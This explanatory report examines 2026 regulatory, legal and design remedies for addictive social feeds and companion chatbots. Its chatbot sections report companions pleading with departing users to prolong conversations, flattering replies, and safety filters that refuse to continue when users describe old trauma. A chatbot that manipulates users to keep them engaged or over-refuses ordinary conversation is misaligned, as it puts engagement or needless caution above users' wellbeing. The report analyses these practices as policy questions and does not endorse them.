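Regulators, courts and companies are changing feeds and companion chatbots without waiting for long experiments. Most of the changes are based on the assumption that design causes harm and that the harm builds up with use. Even if that is right, a remedy can fail because users dismiss it or move to another app. Few people have measured whether users end up better off.

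### What the European Commission alleges

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to users' wellbeing and to take effective measures against those risks. The European Commission's 2026 findings about the design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook are all preliminary, so the companies can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

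The European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) in February and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) in July. In November it announced a third case, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, about "rabbit holes", where a feed keeps showing similar videos to someone who has watched a few. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports what officials want TikTok to do about them.

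| Date in 2026 | Company | What the Commission objects to | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised feed | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective breaks (including at night) and a changed recommender system |
| 10 July | Meta | The same features on Instagram and Facebook | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks and a recommender system less geared to engagement |
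| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image | Recommendations based on what users say they want, not on signals such as viewing time |

A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In November the company called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable.

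Martin reports that investigators in the November case analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they argue that such videos do damage through repetition. They also concluded that TikTok's remedies fail, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This is sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the result.

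If the Commission is right about the videos, it will have established what TikTok showed people. It will not have established how many became ill as a result, but the law does not require that. The law requires TikTok to assess and reduce the risk, and the company's own evidence on this is weak.

TikTok uses "dispersion" software that is meant to avoid runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the company doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so that number doesn't measure whether a lonely girl still gets repeated videos about loneliness. Isola adds that TikTok judges its other safety tools by how many people use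 them, not by what they achieve.

The November finding is the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), and the company has faced no far-reaching consequences so far.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about only one person, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

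Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. Meta says that teen mental health is too complex to link to a single app. YouTube argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked jurors whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm" to Kaley. Under California law, a substantial factor has to be more than trivial but need not be the only cause, and civil jurors need only find it more likely than not. Meta's point about complexity could therefore be true without contradicting the verdict, because jurors could accept that other things had also damaged Kaley's mental health and still find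 against the companies.

The verdict also cannot show how common such harm is. If feeds seriously harmed one teenager in 10,000, that would be 2,000 out of 20 million, and each could have a sound case. Kaley's trial would have looked the same if the rate were one in twenty. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but people who sue are not a random sample of users, so even many verdicts would not reveal the rate.

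The jury also did not say which feature hurt her. The question on the form was about "the design or operation of YouTube" as a whole, so an engineer cannot tell from the verdict whether to remove autoplay, notifications or something else.

The jury also had to consider design apart from content. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as quoted by The American Bazaar (2026). This legal distinction is hard to apply to actual use. Autoplay may affect a girl watching videos about self-harm much more than a man watching woodworking videos. The Commission's November case against TikTok is about this combination of design and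 content.

Meta settled with the plaintiff in a second Los Angeles trial during jury selection in late October, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. The settlement removed a chance to see whether another jury would reach the same conclusion about Instagram.

### What Meta agreed to change

Meta made its largest concessions in another settlement. In August 2026, it settled with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, less than ten days into a trial over harm to children. The states' central claim was that Meta built features that drive compulsive use by children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so that claim remains an allegation. The California Attorney General (2026) said the settlement still needed court approval.

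Under the settlement reported in WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts on minors' posts, and offer young users a non-personalised feed. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, add that Meta must check users' ages and show prompts to pause. The settlement does not cover infinite scroll, which the Commission wants Meta to switch off by default in Europe.

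Meta will pay at least $12 billion, and $5 billion more if the states get its competitors to accept similar obligations. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, paying $116.2 million at once and promising another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Keller considers TikTok's promised changes weaker than Meta's.

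She objects more broadly that the US Constitution's protection of free speech would prevent states from imposing many of these rules by law, and that a private deal gives users, including children, no real chance to challenge them. Others think the settlement is worth having. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who calls the settlement imperfect but says it includes many protections her group has long sought.

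An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If he is right, the public may never learn whether the limits helped, even if it closely follows whether Meta introduces them.

### Time limits and reminders

A time limit can reduce use, but its effect depends on how easily people can get around it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, adults who set their own limits, which they mostly could not override immediately, cut their use by 22 minutes a day. Teenagers could get past TikTok's 60-minute limit by entering a passcode, and a company test found that average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to documents from Kentucky's lawsuit that NPR reported in 2024. The Commission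 says users can also easily dismiss the current tools on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook.

Meta's new limit should be harder to evade because teenagers cannot lift it alone. But Allcott and colleagues studied people who had chosen their limits. Teenagers who did not choose theirs have more reason to look for a way around them, such as borrowing a parent's phone or claiming to be an adult.

She can also open another app. If the limit cuts her Instagram use from three hours a day to two, but she spends 45 minutes of the freed hour on TikTok, her total falls by only 15 minutes. Meta (2026) argues that its limits will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta would benefit commercially if its rivals had to follow the same rules, but its argument may still be correct.

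Another reason to apply a limit to everyone at once is that a girl who puts her phone away at midnight may miss what her friends are saying unless they have to stop too. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment faced the same problem with TikTok. The case for a shared night block therefore rests partly on the view that harm depends on what other people do. Researchers would need to study groups of friends as well as individuals to test that view.

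Spending less time on an app may not improve anyone's mental health. If teenagers use apps heavily because they are already troubled, as defenders of the products believe, a limit will cut their hours without fixing the underlying problem. But if late scrolling keeps them from sleeping, the night block could help a great deal even if their daily total hardly changes.

Meta's limits are too recent for anyone to have followed their effects for a year, but they apply only to users under 18, so researchers could measure sleep and mood in the weeks before and after people's eighteenth birthdays. If the night block helps, sleep should worsen more after the birthday than it did for people who turned 18 before the settlement. Researchers could attribute the change to the end of the block only if it were abrupt, because leaving school or starting a job also affects sleep but rarely happens on a person's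 birthday.

### Changing what the feed recommends

In demanding that TikTok rely on what users say they want, the Commission assumes that engagement is a poor guide to their wishes. Milli and colleagues found some support for this. The feeds they built from tweets that users said they wanted were less angry and hostile than Twitter's own ranking, but the researchers did not follow those users to see whether they felt better. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tracked people for months, and its alternative rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

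The non-personalised feed in Meta's settlement fits more easily with the defenders' view because it leaves the decision to the user. Meta's 2020 experiment suggests that a chronological feed would reduce time on Instagram, but researchers switched participants to that feed, and most teenagers may never look for the setting. Those who do will probably still see posts from accounts that the algorithm led them to follow, as happened on X.

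The Commission proposed stricter rules for children in September 2026. According to Martin, the proposed KIDS Act would prohibit platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when recommending content to children. A platform could meet the literal wording by giving a child's stated preferences a tiny weight in its ranking formula, which would leave the order of posts almost unchanged. Regulators could prevent this by testing whether the feed changes when a child asks for less of something, and whether the change lasts a month.

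TikTok may already have better evidence about such remedies than any outsider. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide.

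His death does not show that the changes would have saved him, because about a tenth of all deaths among users would occur in the group without the changes even if the changes did nothing. But if TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced exposure. Linking both groups to health records or surveys might show whether the changes also protected people. A company that withholds a safety feature from millions of people for comparison should at least publish the results.

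### Keeping young people out

Lawmakers can set an age limit without deciding which feature does the damage. Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The government said the following month that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies acted, but not how many teenagers stopped using the platforms, because one teenager can have several accounts, and someone who loses one may open another or watch videos without logging in. Like TikTok's counts of people using its tools, the figure does not measure depression or sleep.

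Age limits are based on the assumption that feeds do young people more harm than good. Their effect also depends partly on many teenagers leaving together, since a fourteen-year-old loses less by leaving Instagram if her whole class has left. A national limit could therefore work even if trials in which individual teenagers give up social media show no benefit.

In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues for Amnesty International's approach of changing the product for everyone. She wants binding design standards, with companies required to prove that they meet them. An age limit gives a company little reason to improve what people find when they join at 16. It also does nothing for adults, and Allcott and colleagues found so much unwanted use in a sample made up entirely of adults. But nobody yet knows which design standards would protect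 people, and companies can't prove that their products are safe until regulators say what they will measure.

### Rules for companion chatbots

New York and California were among the first places to pass laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

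California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to publish their procedures for dealing with suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind that user every three hours to take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

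The reminders rest on the assumption that users either forget they are talking to a machine or would stop if prompted. Experiments give little support to the first part, and someone who knows that a companion is software can still choose to talk to it instead of seeing a friend. People in De Freitas and colleagues' study felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot that they knew was a chatbot, and in Cheng and colleagues' study, labelling a flattering reply as AI-written did not weaken its effect.

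Reminders every three hours also miss most conversations. A man who talks to a companion for 40 minutes before work, 40 minutes at lunch and two hours at night has spent more than three hours with it, but may never see a reminder mid-conversation. A reminder might prompt someone four hours into a bad night to call a friend, but it might hurt a person who has nobody to call. Operators could test the effects by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders, then asking users a week later how much they had slept and whom they had seen.

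Neither law, as enacted, specifically forbids a companion to plead with a user who says goodbye. Such pleading is one of the few design choices that an experiment has shown to prolong conversations. A ban would also be easy to enforce, because testers could say goodbye to the product a few hundred times and check its replies.

Crisis referrals, by contrast, are meant to get help for someone in danger whatever caused the danger, so they make sense even if companion chatbots mostly attract people who are already distressed. But operators will tell California how many referrals they made, not how many users called the number or were still safe a month later. A company could double its referrals by sending one in reply to every sad message, and some users would probably learn to hide what they felt.

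The same uncertainty affects safety filters, which block or redirect certain replies. Few people would object to a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing methods of suicide, but a filter may also respond to a user's account of an old trauma by giving a phone number and refusing to continue. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update greatly reduced undesirable replies about emotional reliance, but the estimate covered only the replies, not what happened to the people who received them. Users grieved after past changes to Replika and ChatGPT, which shows that altering a companion can itself cause distress.

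### Character.AI and the families' lawsuits

Character.AI has gone further than either law requires. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and directed them to other features, such as interactive stories. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by families, including the one by Sewell Setzer's mother, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

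Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied in its reply that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. These cases concern individual vulnerability as well as design, so even a verdict for a family would not show how many other users are at similar risk, and neither does Kaley's verdict.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversation for minors rests on the assumption that such conversation does them more harm than good. The ban will protect a teenager whose companion was encouraging her to withdraw from her family, unless she moves to another chatbot, but it may leave another teenager with nobody to talk to. To measure the balance, researchers would need to follow both kinds of user after they lost access and record whether they turned to friends, a general assistant or no one.

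### What these remedies leave out

Most legal action has concerned feeds and companions, and very little has concerned delegated judgment. Yet one of the few remedies with a measured benefit is for AI assistants. Maier and colleagues showed people short messages about how they were using an assistant, which helped at least on the same day. No law described here requires anything similar, and companies would have a commercial reason to avoid such messages if users found them annoying.

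If small effects add up across society, different remedies are needed, such as having an assistant spread its suggestions across several parks. A city could test this by counting park visitors before and after the change. For larger institutions, it is unclear which company or official would be responsible for making such a change.
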